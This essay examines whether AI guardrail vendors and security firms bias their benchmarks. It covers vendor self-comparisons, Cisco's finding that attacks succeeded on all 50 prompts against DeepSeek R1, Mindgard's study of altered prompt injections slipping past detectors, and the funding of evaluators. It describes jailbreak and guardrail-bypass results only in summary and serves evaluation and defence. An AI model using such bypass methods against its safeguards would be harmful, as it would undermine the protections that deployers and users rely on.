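The vendor almost always wins. Nine makers of guardrails have published tests of their own products against competitors', mostly in 2025 and 2026. None reported losing overall, and eight came first on their own headline measure. The ninth, Constellation Network, reported that its product Gate AI came first on 8 of 15 public test sets and between second and seventh on the others.

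These nine come from a handful of known examples and a few keyword web searches in early December 2026, so they are not a complete set. One search included the word "outperforms", which favoured wins. Vendors whose products lost also had little reason to publish. The vendors' figures below all come from their own pages and papers.

### The nine comparisons

Most of these tests compare a small security company's product with guardrails from big cloud companies, especially Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DKnownAI Guard, their own Beijing company's product. GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* ranks the company's own ModernGuard first. Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, reported a win for Alice, his employer. Fiddler published its *Enterprise Guardrails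 Benchmarks Analysis* in 2025, about a year and a half before CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler. NeuralTrust reported beating both AWS and Azure, as did General Analysis in *GA Guard Thinking*.

The other three mainly used different competitors. StackOne (2026) compared its free detector with other free ones and labelled its test an "Independent evaluation". The *AgentShield Benchmark* ranks AgentGuard first of seven products. Its maintainer, who posts on Hacker News as doronp, disclosed there that he also runs AgentGuard. Constellation Network announced Gate AI in *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) and published the product's results at launch.

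Many of these testers rank products by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of blocked inputs that were harmful). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a product needs high precision and high recall to score well. Some tests cover jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules.

| Tester and own product | Competitors | Test inputs | Who labelled them | Who set the thresholds | Winner |
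|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: DKnownAI Guard, April 2026 | AWS, Azure, Lakera | 1,018 from eight public sets | The authors relabelled them | The authors | DKnownAI, on recall and false positives |
| GuardionAI: ModernGuard, undated | AWS, Azure, Google | 30 categories of attack, plus harmless inputs | Not stated | The vendor | ModernGuard, on F1 |
| *Gate AI*, May 2026 | Up to 28 on each set | 12,111 from 16 public sets | The sets' makers | The vendor for Gate AI; competitors' scores came from publications | Gate AI on 8 of 15 ranked sets |
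| Johnston: Alice, August 2025 | AWS, Azure, three open detectors | Over 28,000, in 13 languages | Not in the summary | The vendor | Alice, on F1 |
| NeuralTrust, July 2026 | AWS, Azure | 21,600 for jailbreaks | The vendor, using its own categories | The vendor | NeuralTrust, on F1 |
| Fiddler, April 2025 | AWS, Azure, two others | Public sets | The sets' makers | The vendor | Fiddler, on all three tasks |
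| StackOne, early 2026 | Four open detectors | Over 25,000 from three public sets | The sets' makers | The vendor | StackOne, on average F1 |
| *AgentShield Benchmark*: AgentGuard, undated | Six others | 537 test cases | Not stated on the leaderboard | The maintainer | AgentGuard, on a combined score |
| General Analysis: GA Guard, undated | AWS, Azure, Google, GPT-5 | Three public sets | The sets' makers | The vendor | GA Guard, on average F1 |

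AIShield, a Bosch guardrail maker, also says its product significantly outperforms competitors', so counting it would only lengthen the run.

A different headline measure would often have changed the winner. In Johnston's table, Alice leads on F1 and precision, but Deepset's free detector caught more attacks, 95.5% against Alice's 82.6%, although it blocked 77% of the harmless prompts. Azure blocked the fewest harmless prompts, 2.8% against Alice's 5.4%.

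F1 also depends on how many of the test inputs are attacks. On GuardionAI's leaderboard, ModernGuard scores 86.3%, Azure 43.0% and AWS 10.8%. The published error rates imply that more than half of the inputs were attacks. Suppose the same products protected the bank described earlier, which gets 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks:

| Product | Attacks stopped per day | Harmless messages blocked per day | F1 on the leaderboard | F1 at the bank |
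|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 8.5 | 1,630 | 86.3% | 1.0% |
| Azure | 2.8 | 240 | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| AWS | 0.6 | 30 | 10.8% | 2.8% |

The ranking reverses, although the products behave exactly as before. I wouldn't choose AWS on this basis, since a guardrail that stops one attack in eighteen is hardly worth having. But ModernGuard's lead depends on a mix of inputs that few businesses will see.

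GuardionAI ranks four other competitors fifth to eighth but gives no results for them. One is Lakera Guard, which came a close second in DKnownAI's test. Another is a version of Alibaba's Qwen guard, a type of model that had the highest recall in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026). That study measured detection of harmful content rather than prompt injection, so the Qwen model might still have lost to ModernGuard.

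The choice of thresholds gave some vendors a further advantage. NeuralTrust says it caught 18 percentage points more jailbreaks than AWS "at matched false-positive rates". But its product wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless prompts, about 250 of 10,800, while AWS blocked almost none. At its strictest setting, NeuralTrust caught 88.6% of toxic text with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, while AWS caught 88.1% with a rate of 0.0%. Most buyers would prefer AWS there. Fiddler reports each product's "best F1". Its own product gives a continuous score, which allows many possible thresholds, while AWS and Azure offer only low, medium and high. That could account for some of Fiddler's lead over AWS on jailbreaks (0.94 to 0.92).

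*Gate AI* reports losses the most openly, but its method still favours the vendor, Constellation. Constellation trained and tested the detector on different parts of the same 16 public sets, so the test material closely resembled the training data. Most competitors' scores came from other people's papers. In a second comparison, Constellation adjusts Gate AI's threshold to match a competitor's false-positive rate, but shows the result only if the adjustment improves Gate AI's score. On the BIPIA test set, the adjustment turned a deficit of 7.8 points into a lead of 3.9. Constellation discloses this rule and admits that choosing a threshold on the same data used for scoring slightly overstates the result.

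AgentGuard's result is the hardest to check. The maintainer published the test cases and scoring code, so anyone can rerun the open products, but AgentGuard's method is proprietary. AgentGuard entered the *AgentShield Benchmark* through a procedure in which an authority supplies a random seed, and the vendor runs the tests on its own computers and returns a signed record for verification. This is a sensible way to stop a vendor from picking its own test cases if the authority is independent of the vendor, but the same person ran both the benchmark and AgentGuard, the winning product.

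### DKnownAI won by ten messages and by one

Li and colleagues drew 1,018 messages at random from eight public datasets whose makers had labelled every message harmful. They reread each one and judged that 166 posed no real threat, which left 852 that a guardrail should block.

| Product | Harmful messages blocked, of 852 | Harmless messages allowed, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
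| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI came first in both columns, leading Lakera by ten messages in one and AWS by one message in the other. A one-message lead is too small to show which product is better. Whether chance could explain the ten-message lead depends on how many of the same messages DKnownAI and Lakera missed, which the paper doesn't report. If their misses overlapped no more than expected by chance, two equally good products would differ by ten or more messages about one time in five.

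According to the paper, the authors relabelled the messages before sending them to the products, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit the results. But the relabelling could still have favoured DKnownAI, even if everyone did it honestly, because people who work at the company that built a guardrail are likely to share its idea of what counts as harmful.

The published counts let us partly check the effect of the relabelling. Under the original labels, all 1,018 messages count as harmful, and DKnownAI blocked 838 of them, Lakera 833, AWS 760 and Azure 739. The relabelling increased DKnownAI's lead over Lakera from five messages to ten, but DKnownAI would have come first without it.

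The cut-offs matter more. For Azure, the authors counted a message as blocked if the product gave it any severity above zero, a very sensitive setting. For Lakera, they counted only high-confidence detections. A more sensitive setting might have given Lakera the eleven extra detections it needed for first place on recall, while blocking more harmless messages. A fair comparison would set every product to the same false-positive rate, and we can't tell from these figures which product would have won.

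The 166 harmless messages are also unusual because they all came from collections of harmful ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say the low scores on these messages reflect the data, not a fault in the guardrails. But in their conclusion, they describe Azure's low score as a sign of "a common deficiency" in current products.

### Amazon's recall ranges from 6% to 87%

AWS's guardrail caught 87.2% of the harmful messages in DKnownAI's test and 5.7% in GuardionAI's. The table also includes two more vendors and a test from *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), by an engineer at the Belgian consultancy ML6.

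| Tester | AWS recall | AWS false positives | Azure recall | Azure false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 87.2% | 10.2% | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreaks, AWS at its most sensitive | 74.1% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Johnston | 46.3% | 9.8% | 27.3% | 2.8% |
| Sendín | 32.7% | 6.9% | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| GuardionAI | 5.7% | 0.3% | 27.9% | 2.4% |

The two extreme tests differed in at least three ways. Li and colleagues counted a message as blocked if any of six AWS filters caught it, including those for hate, violence and sexual content, while GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Many of Li and colleagues' inputs were plain requests for harmful content, which the extra filters are meant to catch, whereas GuardionAI's included attacks spread over several messages. GuardionAI also set its filters to medium to medium-high sensitivity,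 but Li and colleagues don't report their AWS sensitivity settings.

In NeuralTrust's figures, AWS caught 44.8%, 67.0% or 74.1% of jailbreaks on the same 21,600 prompts, depending on the confidence required to count a detection. That 29-point range gives some idea of how much sensitivity matters, but it is well short of the 81.5-point gap between DKnownAI's result and GuardionAI's. Someone would have to rerun one of those two tests with the other's filters to find out how much of the remaining gap comes from the filters and how much from the inputs.

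The results for AWS and Azure also vary widely between tests, even though the testers have no obvious favourite. None of these five testers sells either product, and the four vendors among them have about as much reason to want one to look bad as the other. AWS had the higher recall in three tests and Azure in two, with gaps ranging from 41 points in AWS's favour to 31 in Azure's. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by Wavestone, another consultancy, found that the cloud guardrails it tested all blocked between 95% and 97% of prompts. If a vendor's product beats a competitor's by 20 points in one test, the choice of test could easily be the reason.

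### Rankings change from one test set to another

Liu, who works at a Japanese university, compared fifteen detectors to measure this problem independently of any vendor's choices. The study covers only detectors that researchers can download, so it doesn't include the AWS, Azure or Lakera products.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by 105. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give -1. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent's tools. The two tests therefore ranked about 53 pairs in the same order and 52 in opposite orders.

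On either test alone, one randomly chosen detector beats another half the time. If the first detector's maker can choose between the two tests, that rises to about 75%, because whenever the detectors rank differently on the two tests, each detector wins one.

Newer tests also disagree with each other. AgentDojo and τ-bench both simulate agents using tools, but Kendall's tau between their rankings of fifteen detectors was only 0.28. About 67 pairs of detectors were in the same order on both tests, and 38 were in the opposite order. With so few detectors, that result is compatible with no relationship between the rankings.

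Some results carried over between tests. Detectors that often blocked harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo tended to do the same on τ-bench (tau 0.67). One detector, Horizon-Labs, came first on both agent tests, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. So a vendor can be right when it says its detector is better than competitors' at a particular job.

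As far as Liu could tell, a detector's performance depended most on whether it had trained on inputs of the same form. The training data for PIGuard, the leader on BIPIA, contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. Training on the wording gave PIGuard no advantage when the surrounding text was new. It caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying a new one.

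A vendor may win its own test without trying to rig it, because training and test data collected by the same company will probably look alike. NeuralTrust concedes that it built its jailbreak test around its own categories and had a "home-field advantage". Its detector for injections hidden in documents and web pages caught 99.8% of them when tested on a held-out part of the training data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models from companies including Meta, Google and IBM on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, suspects that guardrail makers had trained their models on the public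 prompts.

That may be right, but the two groups of prompts also differed in difficulty. The public group included about 500 ordinary, harmless conversations, which are easy to classify. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, and many presented the request as research or business. A guardrail that had never seen any of the prompts could therefore do much worse on the second group. At least one model, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points. A cleaner test would use new prompts of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as the public ones.

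### Testers without a product of their own

In Sendín's test of four guardrails on 80,000 Dutch prompts, Cisco AI Defense came first, with an F1 of 0.845 to Google's 0.802. ML6, the consultancy behind the test, had no guardrail in the comparison, but two months earlier it had announced a partnership with Cisco under which it would help develop Cisco's AI security products (ML6, 2026). The article about the test mentions a connection only in the author's biography, which lists Cisco among several industry collaborations. The win could still be genuine, since Google caught almost exactly the same share of harmful prompts as Cisco but blocked 15.5% of harmless ones, compared with Cisco's 8.9%.

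Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is more open about its sponsor, with "In partnership with NVIDIA" at the top. The models tested include several of NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently. It used three public datasets and published the instructions it gave each model, so a competitor could repeat the test.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which sells no guardrail, built a benchmark called GuardBench from 40 datasets. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best of them scored 86%, and the best model from any other company scored 82%. The GuardBench paper came out before IBM released these models, so the Centre can't have chosen the datasets to suit them. This is better evidence of superiority than any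 of the nine vendor tests. But IBM had a reason to write about this leaderboard that lower-ranked companies lacked, so readers who learn of outside benchmarks from vendors will mostly hear about the ones those vendors won.

A tester with no stake in the result can also produce a misleading ranking. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) compared open guardrails on the BIPIA benchmark, and PIGuard came first. One of the universities behind PIGuard publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (Miller). Mozilla.ai had no obvious reason to favour a university's model. But PIGuard's makers had trained it on BIPIA material, and in Liu's study it came thirteenth of fifteen on another benchmark, AgentDojo. Using a neutral tester removes one source of bias, but the tester still has to check what each product was trained on.

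### Why a run of wins proves so little

Luck alone doesn't explain the nine results. If four equally good products compete in each of eight tests, the chance that the vendor's own product comes first every time is about 1 in 65,000. At least three other explanations remain, and each predicts the same run of wins.

- **Bias in the tests.** The products are equally good, but each vendor picks inputs, labels and thresholds that suit its own.
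- **Real superiority.** Specialist companies make better guardrails than cloud companies for which guardrails are a sideline.
- **Selective publication.** The products are equally good and the tests are fair, but 32 vendors ran one and only the eight winners published.

More wins wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because a hundred vendors could win a hundred published tests under any of them. All three probably contribute.

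Heres and colleagues could learn more from antipsychotic drug trials because rival makers had tested the same two drugs against each other and reached opposite conclusions. None of the nine guardrail makers has published a test of a company that also tested it. The nearest case is StackOne's detector, which came first in StackOne's own test and third in the *AgentShield Benchmark*, behind AgentGuard and Deepset's free detector. The difference could come from bias in either test or both, or from different test cases.

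### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would have three parties separately test each pair of competing guardrails: the two makers and an outsider with no stake in either. All three would test the same versions and set both products to a 1% false-positive rate, but each would choose its own inputs, labels and scoring, as vendors do now. They would register their tests beforehand and hand over all the results, including those they would rather not publish.

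If A is really better, it should lead whether its own maker, B's maker or an outsider runs the test. If the makers are biased, A's lead should be larger when its own maker runs the test than when B's maker does. Subtracting one lead from the other cancels out any real difference between the products, much as Oostrom did by comparing the same drugs under different sponsors. The outsider's result helps show whether both makers exaggerate or only one. To measure selective publication separately, the organisers could ask each maker to mark the results it would have put in a press release, then compare those with the full set.

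The number of pairs needed depends on how much results vary between testers. If A's measured lead has a standard deviation of *s* when neutral testers choose different tests, and each maker adds *b* points to its own product's lead, the two makers' results will differ by 2*b* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*√2. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × 2*s*² ÷ (2*b*)² pairs, or roughly 4(*s*/*b*)².

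The AWS and Azure results give a rough value for *s*. AWS's lead in recall over Azure was 3, 41, 19, -31 and -22 points in the five tests, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Some of that variation comes from different false-positive rates, which the proposed study would hold fixed, so the table also shows a lower value of *s*.

| Variation between testers (*s*) | Pairs needed if each maker adds 5 points | Pairs needed if each maker adds 10 points |
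|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 36 | 9 |
| 30 points | 144 | 36 |

Nine vendors would form 36 pairs, but the pairs wouldn't be independent because each product would appear in eight of them. A study would need more vendors or several tests of each pair. The smallest figure in the table, nine pairs, is also a little low, and eleven would be safer.

Vendors may refuse to take part if they expect to lose. The organisers could then use the method of the expert-witness experiment and hire independent testers, telling each at random that the client was A's maker or B's maker. This would test more precisely whether a client's interest changes the result, since the testers would otherwise be alike. But it would miss any advantage a vendor gets from testing on data that resembles its own training data, so the true effect of vendor-run testing might be larger.

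## Do security vendors find more danger in other companies' products than disinterested testers do?

On 31 January 2025, Cisco reported that DeepSeek R1, a new model from a Chinese developer, had complied with all 50 harmful requests in its test. Cisco called the results "alarming" and stressed the importance of "third-party guardrails". It had a commercial reason to find danger, because it sells such guardrails in AI Defense, a product that uses a similar testing method.

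### Cisco's fifty prompts

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew the 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. They ran an automatic attack program against R1 and several other models, used software to detect refusals, and had people verify the successful attacks. The assessment cost less than $50.

The percentages for the other models come from news reports by SecurityWeek (OpenAI's o1), Capacity Media (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*), and Futurism (Meta's Llama 3.1). The counts and intervals below follow from those percentages.

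| Model | Successful attacks, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 | 96% | 86% to 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1 | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The lower end of R1's interval is 92.9% because an attack program that could beat R1 on only that share of HarmBench prompts would still succeed 50 times out of 50 about 2.5% of the time (0.929⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025). The small sample is therefore a minor weakness. Chance can't explain the gap between R1 and o1, but it could easily explain the two-refusal gap between R1 and Llama 3.1. If two refusals fell at random on two equally weak models, the same model would get both about half the time.

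Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which is fair for o1 and Claude but not for Llama. Cisco also suggested that R1's cheap training methods, including the ones that taught it to reason step by step, may have damaged its safety. Comparing finished models from different companies can't show this, and Llama 3.1, which isn't a reasoning model, failed almost as often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) makes a more useful comparison, between R1 and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3. R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of plain HarmBench requests and V3 to 18%, which partly supports Cisco's suggestion.

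The intervals account only for chance in which 50 prompts Cisco drew, not for its choice of attack program or its scoring rule, which counted a prompt as a failure if the program found any attack that worked. Cisco doesn't report how many attempts the program made per prompt, which can greatly affect the failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of 160 plain requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times, and it gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. Another team had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one attempt each, but the two teams also used different settings and judges.

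Fortune (2025) covered Cisco's 100% figure within two days, and an academic paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), repeated it along with the word "alarming". A reader who found the figure in several places could easily think that several tests had produced it.

### What other testers found in DeepSeek's models

In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek's R1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI doesn't sell guardrails, but the government had an interest in the result. A presidential plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as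 proof that "American AI dominates".

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a testing project at a Beijing institute, covers the same version and reports that 38 of 96 attacks (39.6%) succeeded. DeepSeek also attacked its own model. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of attacks when it ran without the company's filters.

| Tester | Version | Attack success rate | Result that would suit the tester |
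|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | 100% | Danger |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | 94% | Danger |
| DeepSeek | R1, no filters | 86% | Safety |
| Marjanović and colleagues | R1 | 72.5% | None obvious |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 40% | Perhaps safety |

The two testers with a reason to find danger reported the two highest rates, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of five testers would rank those two highest one time in ten. DeepSeek had the strongest reason to report a low rate, yet its figure is higher than the academics'.

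Differences in method could produce the whole spread. CAISI and FlagEval tested the same version and got results 54 points apart, but chance would typically move FlagEval's figure by no more than 10 points either way. The number of attempts could also explain why Cisco's rate is higher than that of Marjanović and colleagues. If one attempt worked 72.5% of the time on every prompt, three independent attempts would work at least once 98% of the time.

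The testers also used different judges. Marjanović and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, while DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A judge's errors affect the reported rate as follows:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on the first model and counts more failures as successes on the second.

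Testers agree much more about the general weakness than about its size. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), another academic study, also found that the models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused every direct request, but 98% to 100% of attacks succeeded. They work for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, so a motive to sell guardrails can't explain their result.

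R1 was less unusual among downloadable models than Cisco's wording implied. Under the attacks that Marjanović and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 76% of the time and Google's Gemma-2-9B 73%, about the same as R1. But not all downloadable models are this weak. CAISI's American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is downloadable, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that attacks on the American models succeeded between 5% and 12% of the time.

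### Did they test what customers use?

Some customers use R1 through DeepSeek's own service, which checks conversations against a list of sensitive words and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review. Others download R1 and run it themselves, with only the protection they add.

DeepSeek's R1 performs very differently with and without its filters. DeepSeek reported a HarmBench safety score of 89.3% with them and 35.0% without them. It attributed the low score partly to copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics, which few people would call dangerous. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions, the filters cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but increased refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek has an interest in showing that its filters work, so these figures also need outside confirmation.

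Cisco doesn't state which product it tested. CAISI ran downloaded DeepSeek models, according to TechRepublic. Outsiders can normally use closed models such as o1 only through the developer's service, so a comparison may be between a Chinese model without filters and an American model with them.

In the academic study *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini and to a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1. They used GPT-3.5 as a first judge, then reread every answer it had marked unsafe or uncertain. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). But OpenAI's filter had rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations. Without those, o3-mini's rate is 15 of 695, or 2.2%, still far below R1's. The rejected prompts were probably among the worst, so we can't tell how o3-mini would have handled them without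 the filter.

Arrieta and colleagues disclose that they had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme. Their ratio of ten to one is close to that of a vendor, Enkrypt AI, whose *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) found R1 "11x more likely" than o1 to produce harmful output. The two tests covered different models, so the agreement is rough, but it gives no sign that Enkrypt inflated the gap.

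A business that downloads R1 and adds nothing gets the weak version, so Cisco was right to warn it. DeepSeek gives similar advice, recommending that developers add controls like its own, and it published the full instructions for its reviewing model. Cisco's advice differs mainly in recommending a third-party guardrail. Cisco's post reports no test of R1 with a guardrail, so it offers no evidence that a bought guardrail would work better than one the customer builds from DeepSeek's instructions.

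### Cisco's 2026 report on closed models

In May 2026, Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a larger study of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and about 470 attacks in longer conversations. The success rate of the attacks in conversations ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on cut Grok's rate to 43.5%, which suggests that reasoning doesn't generally make models less safe, even if it may have done so for R1.

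The report's subtitle says that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. This describes Grok and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73.4%), but only 16.2% of the conversational attacks succeeded against the median model, Claude Opus 4.6. All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. As in some of the gabapentin articles, the headline claim goes beyond results that the authors report openly.

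Conley and Chang acknowledge other limits. They tested base models without the filters and instructions that businesses add. Cisco's team chose some prompts because they were hard, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Some results for a single model and type of harm rest on five attacks, and Conley and Chang warn that a success rate of 0% or 100% can occur by chance in such small groups.

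Their scoring is harder to assess because they took the success labels from Cisco's existing process without rechecking them, and they don't report how many labels came from people and how many from software. They also probably understate their margins of error by treating every attack as independent, although each conversation contained about five. For GPT-5.4, against which 24.7% of these attacks succeeded, the usual formula gives a margin of about 4 points, but the margin would be nearly 9 if all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together.

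### Mindgard's claims about guardrails

Mindgard sells security testing, so it gains when other companies' guardrails look weak. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guardrails on altered versions of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Four of its five authors worked at Mindgard, and all five had posts at Lancaster University.

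Their abstract reports success of "up to 100%", but the average rates varied widely. With one group of methods, prompt injections got past Meta's Prompt Guard 2.8% of the time and ProtectAI's first detector 95.2% of the time. With another group, they got past Prompt Guard 70.4% of the time. A reader who sees only the abstract wouldn't learn that Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the injections that used the first group of methods.

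The test was fairly close to real use, since the researchers put each guardrail in front of a working model and included Microsoft's commercial service. An attack counted as a success if the guardrail labelled the altered message harmless, so scoring required no opinion about harm. But the success rate can include messages that the guardrail would have missed without the alteration, and it doesn't measure whether the model behind the guardrail obeyed. The researchers told the guardrails' makers about the weaknesses before publication, and every maker agreed to it.

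Mindgard's later marketing contains much less evidence. *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* claims that the company has "yet to see" a guardrail that nobody can bypass, but doesn't name the products or count the attempts. The claim is probably true but not very informative, because with enough attempts, something will get past even a guardrail that misses only 1% of attacks. Several customers also came to Mindgard because their guardrails had disappointed them, so its experience may not be typical.

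Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) lists five questions for buyers, which include advice to hire independent testers and to keep testing after they buy. The advice is sensible, given how often guardrail makers win their own comparisons, but it also describes the service Mindgard sells. The post tells buyers to ask which attacks and datasets produced a vendor's accuracy figure, and the same question applies to Mindgard's claim that every guardrail fails.

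### Exaggeration or selective attention?

Vendors have good reason to look hard for failures. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a low success rate can matter. At the median rate in Cisco's 2026 study, ten independent attacks would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers can use attacks as an "existence proof", which shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Vendors have found real weaknesses this way, and testers with other interests have confirmed the one in DeepSeek's models. But an existence proof can't support a ranking of products, and Cisco used its results both to show that weaknesses exist and to rank products.

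It's hard to know whether these vendors would have published a finding of no problem. Cisco does publish low attack success rates for individual models, which is evidence that it doesn't simply suppress reassuring results. But Conley and Chang conclude that no model "eliminates residual iterative risk", which would require an attack success rate of zero. Mindgard's standard, a guardrail that can't be bypassed, is just as strict. Under either standard, a vendor can present almost any result as a reason to buy more testing or protection.

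Vendors also choose which products to test and which results to emphasize. Cisco said it tested R1 because the model had dominated the headlines while few people were discussing its security. Its write-up focused on R1's 50 failures and said little about Llama's 48. Maschmeyer and colleagues found that security companies' reports on hacking were similarly selective.

The evidence for selective attention is stronger than the evidence for exaggerated measurements. Cisco's rate for R1 is the highest of the five, but its scoring rule could explain that, and DeepSeek's own rate isn't far below it. An outsider could check whether Cisco's figure was too high by rerunning the attack program on R1, which can still be downloaded, and having someone with no stake score the answers. Cisco would have to share the program and the 50 prompts, but the original test cost less than $50.

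## How independent are nonprofit and embedded evaluators?

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests AI models, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Ten days after updating that policy in November 2026, Transluce announced that some of its staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks.

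Groups such as Transluce and METR don't rely on selling guardrails for income, so an alarming result doesn't bring them customers as it might for Cisco. But they can depend on developers for money, computing power, staff and access to models.

### Fees and donations

Transluce describes all the employees' gifts as unrestricted, and it took no money from the developers themselves. It had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, but the policy allows developers to pay for them as long as both sides disclose the payment.

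People with a stake in AI developers may have given more than 38% of the revenue, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. That would exclude gifts from outside investors and from someone who had left Anthropic a year earlier but still owned shares.

It's hard to say which way these donations would push Transluce's results. Losing the Anthropic donors would cost it nearly a third of its revenue, so it has a reason not to upset them. But people who fund a group that looks for faults in AI models may want it to find them, even in their own employer's models. Transluce is also assessing OpenAI from the inside, and Anthropic's employees gave it about five times as much as OpenAI's did, which could make it harsher on OpenAI than a neutral tester would be. Transluce seems to have considered this, because it promises that when it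 publishes findings about a particular system, it will disclose funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

METR has stricter rules. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That wording doesn't mention investors or former employees. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

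Apollo Research may have a different kind of conflict of interest. Its website promotes its tool, Watcher, alongside its research on deceptive models. If businesses pay for Watcher, finding that models deceive their users could help Apollo sell it, much as finding vulnerabilities in a model helps a security vendor sell its products.

### Free computing and the next invitation

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. METR benefits financially when it uses free tokens for research and engineering, because it would otherwise have to pay for them. Free tokens for testing the provider's own model are hardly a gift, since an evaluator shouldn't have to pay the company it is evaluating.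 METR doesn't state the value of the free tokens, so outsiders can't compare them with its donations.

Transluce may also accept free computing and promises to disclose it in any research that uses it. OpenAI is covering the computing costs of Transluce's six-week pilot.

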